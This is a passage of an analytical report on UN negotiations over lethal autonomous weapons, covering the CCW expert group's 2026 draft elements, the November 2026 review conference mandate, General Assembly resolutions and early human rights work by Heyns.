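Delegations called their draft description of autonomous weapons a "characterisation" rather than a "definition" so that they could revise it later. It covers a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" because it is in the group's mandate and title, according to SIPRI's 2026 yearbook. Others feared it would exempt weapons that only wound people or destroy equipment, so a sub-paragraph was added under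 which a weapon still counts even if a particular use kills nobody. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes worries that adding "identify" to "select and engage" would shrink the category, since a system would then have to perform three tasks alone instead of two.

The most important choice was to judge a system by what it can do, whatever purpose its makers had in mind. The chair put this on record on the last evening, adding that the group had considered and not adopted wording based on purpose or main function. In the United Nations transcript of that meeting, he also explains a late addition. A weapon falls inside the characterisation if an officer chooses a category of targets and the weapon selects which objects within it to strike. If the officer picks out a particular formation, that is a "specific group of targets" and,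 by implication, the weapon falls outside.

This wording improves on the blinding laser protocol, where governments argued about the words "specifically designed". It covers a drone with an autonomous mode even if a pilot usually flies it. The exception for specific groups will cause arguments, though, because it is unclear whether an officer who picks out "the vehicles in that valley" has chosen a specific group.

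The second element confirms that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons as it governs all others. That law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to refrain from attacks when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain, and to take feasible precautions. Just Security, a law and security journal, called the application of existing law the central principle of the group's work. It is also the least surprising element, since hardly any government had denied that the law applied.

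The talks also agreed that states may not use weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot be used lawfully. They also may not use weapons whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The second ban is more specific, because a military lawyer can apply it to a particular machine in a particular place. In the preamble to resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly reaffirmed that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and a few lines later it welcomed the GGE's work. The Assembly was in a sense reusing the GGE's rule, but both bodies could have taken it from the law itself.

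Neither prohibition covers autonomous weapons that target people. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using such weapons would not seriously risk breaking the law, since a machine may fail to recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. The ICRC proposed banning them but endorsed the draft as a basis for negotiation.

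The draft says users need "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the weapons within the law, and it lists measures that this involves. People have to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The system must not significantly change its mission parameters without a person's intervention, including by learning during the mission. Operators should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should disable or destroy itself. For example, a commander who sends a drone to hunt radars would decide beforehand how long it flies, over what area and how many radars it may hit. The drone could then choose among the radars it finds.

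Risk measures should cover a weapon's life cycle. States should review the legality of weapons before fielding them, and again after changes that affect targeting. They should test the weapons, train the operators, and reduce both bias in the data and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Delegations disagreed about how realistic the tests had to be. In the final rounds, one argued that tests must reflect the unpredictability of real combat, according to a United Nations transcript.

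**Accountability.** States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions. Under the draft, states would provide understandable interfaces and clear instructions, investigate incidents that may involve violations, and act on the results. Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed these measures in March but argued that nobody can be meaningfully accountable for a weapon without meaningful control over it. This link matters in investigations because a commander who could not have known what the weapon would do has a good defence.

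### The draft of December 2025 and the text of September 2026

Comparing the December draft with what the group adopted nine months later shows which of these provisions survived.

| Provision | 18 December 2025 | By 4 September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characterisation | Any system that can identify, select and engage without an operator's intervention | Same test, with separate treatment of a "specific group of targets" | Kept, slightly narrower |
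| Ban where users cannot anticipate and limit the effects | Present | Present | Kept |
| Human judgement and control | Needed for compliance with "international law, in particular IHL" | Needed for compliance with the law of armed conflict | Kept, narrower |
| Legal reviews | States "should" conduct them | "Must" | Firmer |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference | Deleted |
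| Design and development | Designers and developers must take the rules into account | No reference | Deleted |
| Restriction to "military objects" | Present | Gone from the July draft | Deleted before the last session |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | No reference | In the July draft, then removed | Added and deleted |

The removal of the four words in the bottom row drew the most attention. They were already missing in December, and observers asked for their return in January, as Acheson reported. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked again in March. By July they were back in paragraph 39(c) of the chair's draft report. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair acknowledged that some delegations found the terms a problem and others thought them essential to lawful use, and asked both sides to look for a compromise instead of arguing about deletion.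 The words were removed again on the final day.

The ICRC had read paragraph 39(c), since dropped, together with the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate. The ban puts the burden on the person who launches the weapon. Paragraph 39(c) would have put part of it on those who build and test the system, by requiring functions that are adequately predictable and reliable. Without that paragraph, users must still foresee the effects, but the text gives much less guidance on what kind of machine would let them do so. Removing the references to design and development also leaves more of the burden on users.

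The restriction to military objects was dropped more quietly, before July. The ICRC read it as limiting targets to things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. To illustrate the danger of going beyond that limit, it described a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A human observer might notice the change, but a machine with the bus on its target list might not.

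IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays the Washington Post's reconstruction of the last day, which drew on documents and three people who knew about the closed talks. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly fifteen hours revising the document, after the UN had switched off its cameras and campaigners had left the room at the organisers' request. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly twice as many as many others. According to the Post, the two delegations removed a requirement for people to review AI-identified targets before an attack. The closest provision in the December draft was vaguer and called for a human assessment of legal obligations with regard to identifying, selecting and engaging targets.

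Human Rights Watch (2026) also named Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. It says the adopted version refers only to humanitarian law, while earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole. The chair used a slightly wider phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict."

Austria congratulated the chair but complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been lost. It still called the remaining common ground no minor feat, and argued that another mandate merely to discuss would solve nothing. Human Rights Watch also adjusted its position. In the last week of the meeting it warned that anything weaker than the draft would undo years of progress, but three days after the adoption it called the weaker text a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Campaigners may have been making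 the best of what they had. But for anyone who wants a treaty, an imperfect text with Russian and American consent is more useful than a better draft without it.

It is less clear how fully states consented. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding, which it asked the chair to record, that the elements create no new legal obligations and do not expand old ones. It declared that each state had to apply the paragraphs containing "must", including the one on legal reviews, only as far as its existing obligations went. Türkiye has not joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that makes such reviews compulsory, so on its reading the one provision that became firmer changes nothing for Türkiye. It added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Russia told the next meeting that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions.

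These statements make the elements fairly weak evidence of a norm. All the CCW's parties, which Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) counts as 128, let the text through, at least one of them after explaining that it would change nothing. But a government that expected a text to have no effect would hardly send ten lawyers to spend fifteen hours cutting it. The governments with the most to lose evidently thought that someone would eventually cite it against them.

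### How far "human control" has travelled

The history of the phrase "meaningful human control" gives a better idea of the talks' influence than the adoption of any report. The NGO Article 36 proposed the phrase to CCW delegates in 2014. The borrowing is documented because the proposal's source and date are known and it was addressed to the diplomats who took up the phrase.

The CCW then dropped "meaningful" from its drafts. On 1 September 2026 two civil society organisations held an event alongside the talks with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title, according to UNODA's list. The replacement phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", appears to combine wording from several sources. "Human judgement" is the American term, used in the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons since November 2012. Britain's defence ministry had promised "context-appropriate human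 involvement" in a 2022 policy. Most other delegations wanted "control".

In March 2026 the United States tried to take "control" out again. Varella (2026) reported in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* that it proposed "good faith human judgement and care", which many delegations rejected as too weak to protect civilians. Some governments argued that human control does not appear in existing humanitarian law. Pakistan answered that delegations should ask whether a safeguard could deal with the problems of this century, not how old the term was. Belgium warned against a "consensus spree" in which the group kept deleting paragraphs until everyone agreed.

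The final text still refers to control. When the chair and Türkiye spoke about that text, both put "control" first and used "human" only to describe "judgement". If the new order was deliberate, it leaves some room to argue that a machine may exercise part of the control. Human Rights Watch nevertheless reads the text as requiring human control and judgement.

Russia's position shows that states can all use the term campaigners wanted, "human control", without agreeing on what it means. In 2019 Russia objected to references to human control. In September 2026 its delegate called human control an important means of ensuring compliance with the law, but added that each state should decide what form the control takes.

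The CCW talks and the ICRC borrowed from each other. The ICRC had used the term "critical functions" since 2014 to mean selecting and attacking targets, and the GGE's chair used it in the title of a background paper, which is listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The group's 2023 conclusions and the rolling text also repeated the ICRC's limits on target types, duration and area. In August 2026 the ICRC said the parties must not lose "human judgement and control", a phrase it took from the chair. ICRC lawyers had attended the talks throughout, so the overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence.

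The American directive predates the CCW talks, and the United States carried its language into the group. Sari (2026), a legal scholar at the University of Exeter, compares the chair's characterisation with the Pentagon's definition. Both depend on whether a machine can engage targets without an operator, but the Pentagon wrote its definition first, so the resemblance cannot show that the CCW influenced Washington. Britain's 2022 policy came after eight years of talks in which British diplomats had taken part. The talks could plausibly have had some influence on it, though the policy could equally have shaped what those diplomats said later. The set of elements was only three months old in early December 2026, and ministries rarely rewrite doctrine that fast.

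The last link, from the CCW talks to US-Chinese statements on human control, is the weakest. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already committed to keeping a person in the loop for such decisions in its 2022 nuclear posture review, and nuclear planners had worried about automatic launch long before the CCW took up the subject. In November 2026 President Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. According to Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account had the two countries keeping AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military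 decisions made with AI, but that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

The words are the same as in Geneva, but nothing on the public record connects the two uses. Leaders may have chosen "human control" because the CCW had made it familiar to their officials, or because it is the obvious thing to say about a dangerous machine. The first explanation fits the American side particularly poorly, because its diplomats had spent part of that same year trying to keep the phrase out of the CCW text.

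Companies have started using the phrase as well. Early in 2026 the AI developer Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model for fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI reached its own agreement. Varella quotes the reported wording of OpenAI's contract, which bars its system from independently directing such weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". A contract like this could affect conduct more directly than a GGE report does. But the American directive uses the word "judgement" rather than "control", so how much the clause forbids depends on rules that the Pentagon can change. Again, the only evidence that the talks influenced the wording is its resemblance to theirs.

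### The people who stayed

Twelve years of meetings have produced a small community of specialists. Acheson was reporting on the talks in 2017 and still doing so in 2026. The ICRC, Article 36 and Stop Killer Robots have followed the subject through every change of mandate. The chairs changed more often, with six between 2017 and 2026, until In den Bosch held the post for three years in a row. His long tenure probably helped, because he had written every version of the draft and could remember the reasons for its wording.

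Some people involved in the talks have taken their experience elsewhere. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Indian diplomat who chaired the GGE's first two years, became the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology in 2022 and worked on the UN's wider plans for AI. Netta Goussac was a legal adviser at the ICRC when she co-wrote a 2020 study with SIPRI on the practical elements of human control. She later joined SIPRI, and in March 2026 she returned to the GGE to brief delegates on how armies could use their purchasing rules to enforce legal limits on military AI. Gill's case is more striking for AI diplomacy, although he might well have had the same career without the CCW. Goussac's is better evidence of a network, because she worked on the same problem at both institutions and then brought the results back to the GGE.

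The group also trains newcomers. During the last session the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, ran four early-morning workshops in which delegates worked through realistic battlefield scenarios and the legal questions they raise. It had previewed a field manual along the same lines in March. That month, researchers from the University of Halle's *ACGO at GGE on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) project also handed out a questionnaire on national positions and talked with delegations, including the German, Austrian and American ones. If the team publishes the answers, they will be better evidence than attendance lists of whether the regular delegates have come to think alike.

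The military lawyers, campaigners and Red Cross staff at the talks do not yet form an epistemic community by Haas's standard, because they have no shared policy project. They can now discuss engagement limits, automation bias and legal reviews without stopping to define them, which few diplomats could have done in 2014. But some want a treaty that bans weapons aimed at people, while others think existing law is enough and came to make sure that the text did not go beyond it. Expertise has also spread unevenly. On the last night, when small changes of wording mattered most, the two largest teams of lawyers belonged to governments that wanted the text to do less.

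## Why the talks have produced no treaty, and what moved to the General Assembly

The CCW's consensus rule covers a meeting's agenda as well as the texts it produces. A government can therefore object before any discussion of weapons begins, as Russia has done repeatedly since 2023. These disputes explain some of the delay. The rest comes from disagreement over whether autonomous weapons require new law at all, which decided the outcome of the November 2026 review conference.

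### How one objection stops a meeting

A CCW meeting opens with the chair proposing an agenda, rules of procedure and a timetable. Delegates can begin formal discussion of the first item only if no party objects. If one does, the chair can bargain with the objector in private, let delegates talk informally, or limit the meeting to what everyone will accept.

In November 2023 Russia objected to the participation of observers, who may speak but have no say in decisions. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*, delegates then held the entire three-day meeting informally for the first time and negotiated its outcome behind closed doors. That meeting gave the GGE its three-year mandate.

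The argument resumed a year later. The speaker list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024) shows Russia speaking six times on the agenda and rules of procedure, and fifteen other delegations speaking on the same item, before the meeting again went into informal mode.

In 2025 the parties avoided the argument by meeting only briefly. Arthur Kafeero of Uganda, who presided on 12 November, told delegates that he had accepted a shortened format as a condition of his nomination. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* gives the session's length as 31 minutes. Delegates skipped the general debate, adopted the final report and fixed the dates of the 2026 meetings. Two months earlier Brazil had told the GGE, on behalf of 42 countries, that the chair's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations within the CCW. The 42 countries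 submitted the same statement to the November meeting, but delegates did not discuss it because there was no general debate.

None of this stopped the drafting, because the GGE kept its ten days a year. But governments can change the GGE's mandate at the annual meeting of parties, and that meeting was reduced to half an hour. This left a group of 42 states that wanted to move to negotiations a year early with no practical way to press for it.

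Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, traced the dispute to the European Union, and it had little to do with autonomous weapons. The EU has attended as an observer since the first review conference in 1995 and has lately used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. Russia wanted to confine observers to one slot at the end of the day, require them to speak "in a non-politicised manner", and end the whole slot if any party complained of a breach. Ireland called this a prospective veto over what observers say. Germany argued that it would take away the powers of the conference president. The United States also objected to the conditions, although it agrees with Russia about a treaty.

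The dispute disrupted two smaller meetings in the week before the review conference. On 12 and 13 November 2026, the parties to the protocols on explosive remnants of war and on mines were due to review what governments were doing to reduce the harm from those weapons, but both meetings ended without adopting an agenda.

When a forum works by consensus, any quarrel between its members can hold up its work, including its work on AI. This is a simpler explanation for the delays than an attempt to block a weapons treaty, though they may also have been partly that. Russia also held up meetings on mines, where nobody was proposing new law.

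Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW has drifted from an aspiration to a requirement for any action, and that this rewards whoever is most willing to withhold agreement. The consensus rule comes only from the conferences' own procedure, so the parties could in principle change it, but under present practice they would need consensus to do so.

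### The review conference of November 2026

Russia blocked the agenda on the morning the Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva, Monday 16 November, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. The delay was shorter than some diplomats had feared. By Tuesday delegations were discussing the mandate, and Pakistan told the conference that the decision on it would make or break the convention's credibility.

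Outside pressure for a treaty was heavy. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged negotiations on a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in a video message (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The ICRC wanted binding rules drafted within a year, and Pope Leo XIV had also called for action.

Governments started the week far apart:

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol within one year. About a dozen states backed that deadline.
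- A more cautious proposal, to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, had the support of a clear majority.
- The United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).
- Russia held that existing humanitarian law already governs the weapons. Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow that would allow agreement to "negotiations" of any kind.

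Delegates produced the final mandate by rewriting the 2028 proposal over about a day and a half. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the changes as they appeared on screen in the closed meeting.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
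| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly "specify" and "codify" existing law |
| Friday night | A plain "protocol", then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no reference to prohibitions and restrictions |

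Løvold works for Lex International, a fund that campaigns for a treaty, and some of his account comes from talk in the corridors. But a draft that Reuters saw on Friday supports his account of the direction of the changes. It put off binding rules and asked states to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures", as The Straits Times relayed in *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

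The term "framework protocol" puzzled people who knew the convention, because the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. It was probably chosen because Russia's delegates had no instructions to oppose it. By 2 a.m. on Saturday the majority had given up any commitment to a binding text, but Russia still refused both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates adopted the result between 4:30 and 5 a.m.

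Under the decision, the GGE will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems. It will then recommend whether the parties should adopt that text as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to JURIST. Any single government, including one that wants a treaty, can block a decision on legal force that it dislikes, first in the group and then among the parties. Fifty states refused a weak protocol on cluster munitions in 2011, and some of them could refuse a voluntary text in 2028 if they thought it would prevent a stronger one.

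The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" affects what governments have promised more than what the group does in its meetings. Governments with a mandate to negotiate a protocol are presumed to want one, but under a mandate to elaborate an instrument, a government can take part in every session and then recommend nothing binding.

The new mandate still goes a small step beyond the earlier ones. In 2021 the review conference asked the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 the parties asked for "a set of elements of an instrument". Now they have asked for the instrument itself.

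Reactions to the outcome were predictably divided. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and his foreign ministry called it a "significant step forward" after more than ten years. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that one could see the glass as half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an NGO that works on risks from advanced technology, complained in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that states had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year".

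Frederico Meyer, Brazil's disarmament ambassador, had sponsored the one-year deadline, but on the last day he argued for accepting a compromise. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," he told reporters, and he thought no deal would be terrible for the UN. That judgement probably explains the outcome better than the Russian objections alone, since the majority could also have refused the final wording and gone home without a mandate but preferred to keep the talks alive.

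The consensus rule explains why there is no treaty, but the lack of one that binds the big arms producers is due to their own positions. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. Two thirds of the CCW's 128 parties is 86, so if nearly all of the 98 were parties, a two-thirds rule like the one used for the landmine treaty would have produced a negotiating mandate that week. Russia and the United States would still not have joined the treaty.

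Russia, the United States and Israel all oppose binding rules. But the United States proposed an outcome it could accept, though a distant and optional one, while the reported objections to particular words in the last hours came from Russia. It isn't clear whether the United States would have blocked the two o'clock version, since Russia's objections meant it didn't have to take a position.

### The General Assembly's resolutions

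While the GGE worked on its elements in Geneva, the UN General Assembly in New York, where every UN member has a vote, was considering the same subject. Resolutions begin in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then go to the full Assembly for confirmation.

Austria led the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) gives the committee vote as 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained. The United States is in neither group.

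| Year | First Committee vote (for, against, abstaining) | What the resolution set in motion |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | A report by the secretary-general, and a place on the next year's agenda |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | Consultations in New York, open to every UN member |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | A call on the CCW to complete its set of elements with a view to future negotiations |

The committee passed a fourth resolution in the autumn of 2026 with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

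Small changes in these totals mean little, since they depend partly on which states are present. In 2024, for example, the number in favour rose from 161 in the committee to 166 in the full Assembly because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added their votes, as *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* explains. Support in the committee stayed nearly flat over four years, beginning at 164 and ending at 163.

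The votes also overstate support for a treaty. In the same autumn that 163 states voted for the resolution, only 98 supported or were open to a binding instrument, by the campaign's own count. About 65 governments were therefore willing to vote for more attention to the subject but not to consider a binding instrument. A resolution is still only an adopted text, but it is slightly better evidence of a norm than a consensus decision because each government's vote is recorded.

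The resolutions did change who could take part. The first one led to the secretary-general's 179-page report of July 2024, which WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 GA1HS Study Guide* (2025) reproduces. The 2025 consultations were the first talks on the subject to include all states, as Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) pointed out. They gave the sixty-odd UN members outside the CCW their first forum for discussing a draft that might later bind them.

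The Assembly can also consider a wider range of issues. The 2025 resolution expressed concern about an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, and the weapons reaching armed groups and other non-state actors (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The set of elements deals almost entirely with lawful use in armed conflict. Switzerland, a firm supporter of the CCW, acknowledged in 2025 that some of the problems go beyond humanitarian law and need a broader discussion of peace and security.

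### What a majority can do

The Assembly's resolutions on disarmament are recommendations and do not legally bind its members. It can ask for reports, set up consultations and, most importantly, call a conference to negotiate a treaty, under rules that let a majority adopt the text.

States have turned to the General Assembly for weapons treaties before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates the international sale of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority within days. The treaty is in force, but Russia never signed it and the United States never ratified it. The Assembly also called the conference that adopted the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no state with nuclear weapons has joined.

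Both cases suggest that an Assembly treaty on autonomous weapons could exist within a couple of years, probably with a hundred or so members but without the largest producers. Its value would depend on how many armies buy these weapons rather than develop their own, and on whether a rule can restrain countries that reject it. The landmine treaty did restrain some of the countries that rejected it for a time.

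Negotiators wrote the Arms Trade Treaty under a consensus rule, which let the objectors shape the text. In 2013 they adopted it without the objectors, who later refused to join. Similarly, if the Assembly took over the GGE's elements, supporters of a treaty would inherit wording that Russian and American lawyers had cut back, with no guarantee that either country would join. They might reasonably want to put the deleted paragraphs back.

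### Staying in the CCW, or leaving it

Supporters of the CCW first point out that the major military powers take part in it and did not block the set of elements. Switzerland (2024) described the GGE as "uniquely placed" because of its composition and the expertise it had built up over more than ten years. A New York conference would have to recruit that expertise again, and many of the military lawyers who have it work for governments that might not come. Russia and Britain also call the CCW the right place for the subject, though Russia's support carries less weight because it can block new rules there.

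Support for the CCW from states that do want a treaty is more persuasive. In 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, said they were ready to move towards negotiations "within the CCW". By August 2026 more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, according to Stop Killer Robots. These governments could have turned to the General Assembly, and had already voted for its resolutions, but they wanted to try Geneva first. They presumably thought that rules accepted by the countries with the weapons would be worth the wait.

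There is also an institutional argument for the agreement. Negotiators leaving the last session told NPR that it showed the UN's disarmament machinery could still function. Their point is plausible, even if it may sound self-serving, because a collapse in November would also have affected the convention's other work at a time when delegates to its meetings on mines and explosive remnants could not even agree on an agenda.

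Those who want to leave the talks point to how long they have taken. By the time the new mandate runs out in 2028, they will have lasted fifteen years. On the last day Løvold told Reuters that the draft looked designed to keep the talks "trapped in the dysfunctional consensus process for years to come". Austria had warned in September against another mandate merely to discuss, and the new one is only a little firmer. Before the conference Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, told a radio interviewer that Norway and other countries should prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. The ICRC in Geneva has been more careful. It has attended the CCW talks from the beginning, and after the conference it repeated its call for binding rules.

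Meanwhile, the weapons are spreading, although the evidence is less clear than campaigners suggest. Reuters reported that armies had used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and NPR cited a UN finding that drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026. Those reports are mainly about drones with a person somewhere in control. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few places, but that armies have not deployed them widely. If that is right, the argument for haste rests on what is about to happen, but it is still a good argument. Governments agreed on the laser protocol before any major army depended on the weapon, and after two more years of drafting it may be too late to do the same for autonomous weapons.

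Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute adds that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or build such weapons. This makes delay more dangerous, but neither a CCW protocol nor an Assembly treaty would bind criminal groups directly. States would have to control sales and components, and the GGE's elements contain little about either.

Governments can work in both forums. Austria led the first resolution in New York and was also one of the seven states that asked the CCW for a treaty within a year. But small delegations may have the staff for only one set of meetings.

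### Did Geneva hold New York back?

If the CCW displaced a better process, that process would most likely have been in the General Assembly. Part of the record supports the claim that it did. The New York consultations were informal and led to no negotiation, and the 2025 resolution sent the subject back to Geneva by asking the CCW to finish its elements first. Switzerland said in 2025 that it supported launching negotiations once the GGE had completed its mandate, and that the CCW was "the most suitable forum" for them. That comes close to declining a rival process because talks were already under way, but Switzerland was stating a preference and gave no sign that it would have backed a New York treaty without the GGE.

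The end of the GGE's mandate was another test of whether the CCW talks had been holding governments back. Reports by Reuters, the Associated Press and NPR from the last two days of the conference mention campaigners asking for a separate process, but no offer of one like Norway's in 2006. Two weeks is too short a time to conclude much from this. If a sponsor comes forward in 2027, it will suggest that the talks had been holding governments back. If none does, the more likely obstacle is that few governments want to sponsor a treaty without the countries that make the weapons. The new mandate makes a lack of sponsors harder to interpret, because any government that would rather not act can now say it is waiting for 2028.

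The Geneva talks did contribute to the discussions in New York. The GGE's chair, In den Bosch, briefed the 2025 consultations on his group's mandate, which he called a "carefully crafted formula", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. He also briefed First Committee delegates on the rolling text, as UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* describes. Several delegates responded by recalling the 2026 deadline for a finished treaty that the secretary-general and the ICRC's president had set in October 2023.

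That deadline may be a sign of influence in the opposite direction, from New York to Geneva. The First Committee passed its first resolution on the subject at the start of November 2023. About two weeks later the CCW's parties gave the GGE a mandate that mentioned an "instrument", a word missing from the 2021 wording, and asked for a report by the end of 2026. Governments that feared the subject would move to New York had a reason to offer more in Geneva. The timing fits, but the date at least has another explanation. The next review conference was due in 2026, so the GGE would have reported then anyway.

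The elements have gained little support beyond the group that wrote them. By August 2026, more than 70 states had accepted the text as a basis for negotiations, and 66 of them were parties to the CCW. Very few UN members outside the convention had endorsed it, although they would have a vote on it in New York and no say over it in Geneva until they joined.

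## UN human rights bodies and AI

The UN first considered autonomous weapons as a question about the right to life, and the CCW took them up later. Human rights bodies have kept working on them, over India's objections, and have also dealt with civilian AI. These bodies interpret treaties that most states have already joined, so they don't have to wait for a new one, but they cannot make a government or a company comply.

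### The bodies and their powers

Several bodies share the work, and only one of them, the Human Rights Council, consists of governments.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Council | 47 states, which the General Assembly elects for three-year terms | Adopt resolutions, commission studies, appoint investigators |
| Special rapporteurs | Unpaid independent experts whom the Council appoints | Report on a subject, write to governments, visit countries that agree |
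| Advisory Committee | 18 experts whom the Council elects | Write studies at the Council's request |
| High Commissioner's office | UN officials | Report, advise governments, speak publicly |
| Treaty committees | Experts whom each treaty's parties elect | Interpret the treaty, review states' records, hear complaints from individuals where the state allows it |

The Human Rights Council decides by majority, so a single state can call for a vote on a text but cannot block it. According to the Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 60th session of the Human Rights Council*, members adopted all 37 texts they considered in autumn 2025, 30 by consensus and seven by vote.

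AI comes within the mandate of these bodies when it affects a right that a treaty protects. Facial recognition cameras that identify protesters affect privacy and peaceful assembly, and welfare software that flags poor neighbourhoods for fraud checks may discriminate. A weapon that kills without a human decision raises questions about the right to life. But the Human Rights Council cannot ban a category of weapon, and its experts, many of them lawyers, cannot test whether a powerful model is safe. These bodies also have limited power over companies, because human rights treaties bind states. In 2011 the Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which expect every company to respect rights wherever it operates, but companies face no penalty for ignoring them.

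### What Heyns proposed

Philip Alston, the special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked in 2010 for a group of experts on military robots. His successor, Christof Heyns, had to repeat the request in 2013. Heyns's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) used the definition of autonomous weapons that both the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch had already endorsed. It put the wording of the Pentagon's directive, then five months old, on record at the Human Rights Council before the CCW had discussed the subject.

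Heyns thought robots might be able to obey the laws of war in certain circumstances, especially alongside human soldiers. He also reported the argument in their favor that some of these weapons could save lives, so rejecting them outright might itself fail to protect life.

His main objection was that a person must take the decision to kill and bear the responsibility for it, however well the machines perform. Machines cannot do this, he argued, because they "lack morality and mortality". He cited a legal version of the argument by the philosopher Peter Asaro, who held that a killing no human has decided on is inherently arbitrary. Human rights law forbids arbitrary killing, so if Asaro is right, better sensors would not make the weapons lawful, even against enemy soldiers. If he is wrong, the question is whether a particular machine can tell a soldier from a civilian, which is closer to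 what the CCW's delegates have mostly discussed.

Heyns also considered the use of these robots outside war, where the law on killing is stricter. He warned that governments could turn them on demonstrators and political enemies, and cited the observation that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups.

He wanted the Council to call for national moratoria on testing, producing, transferring and using the weapons until states had agreed on a framework. He also wanted the High Commissioner to convene a panel of lawyers, roboticists, soldiers and philosophers to report within a year. His recommendations did not mention the CCW.

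### How the subject reached the CCW

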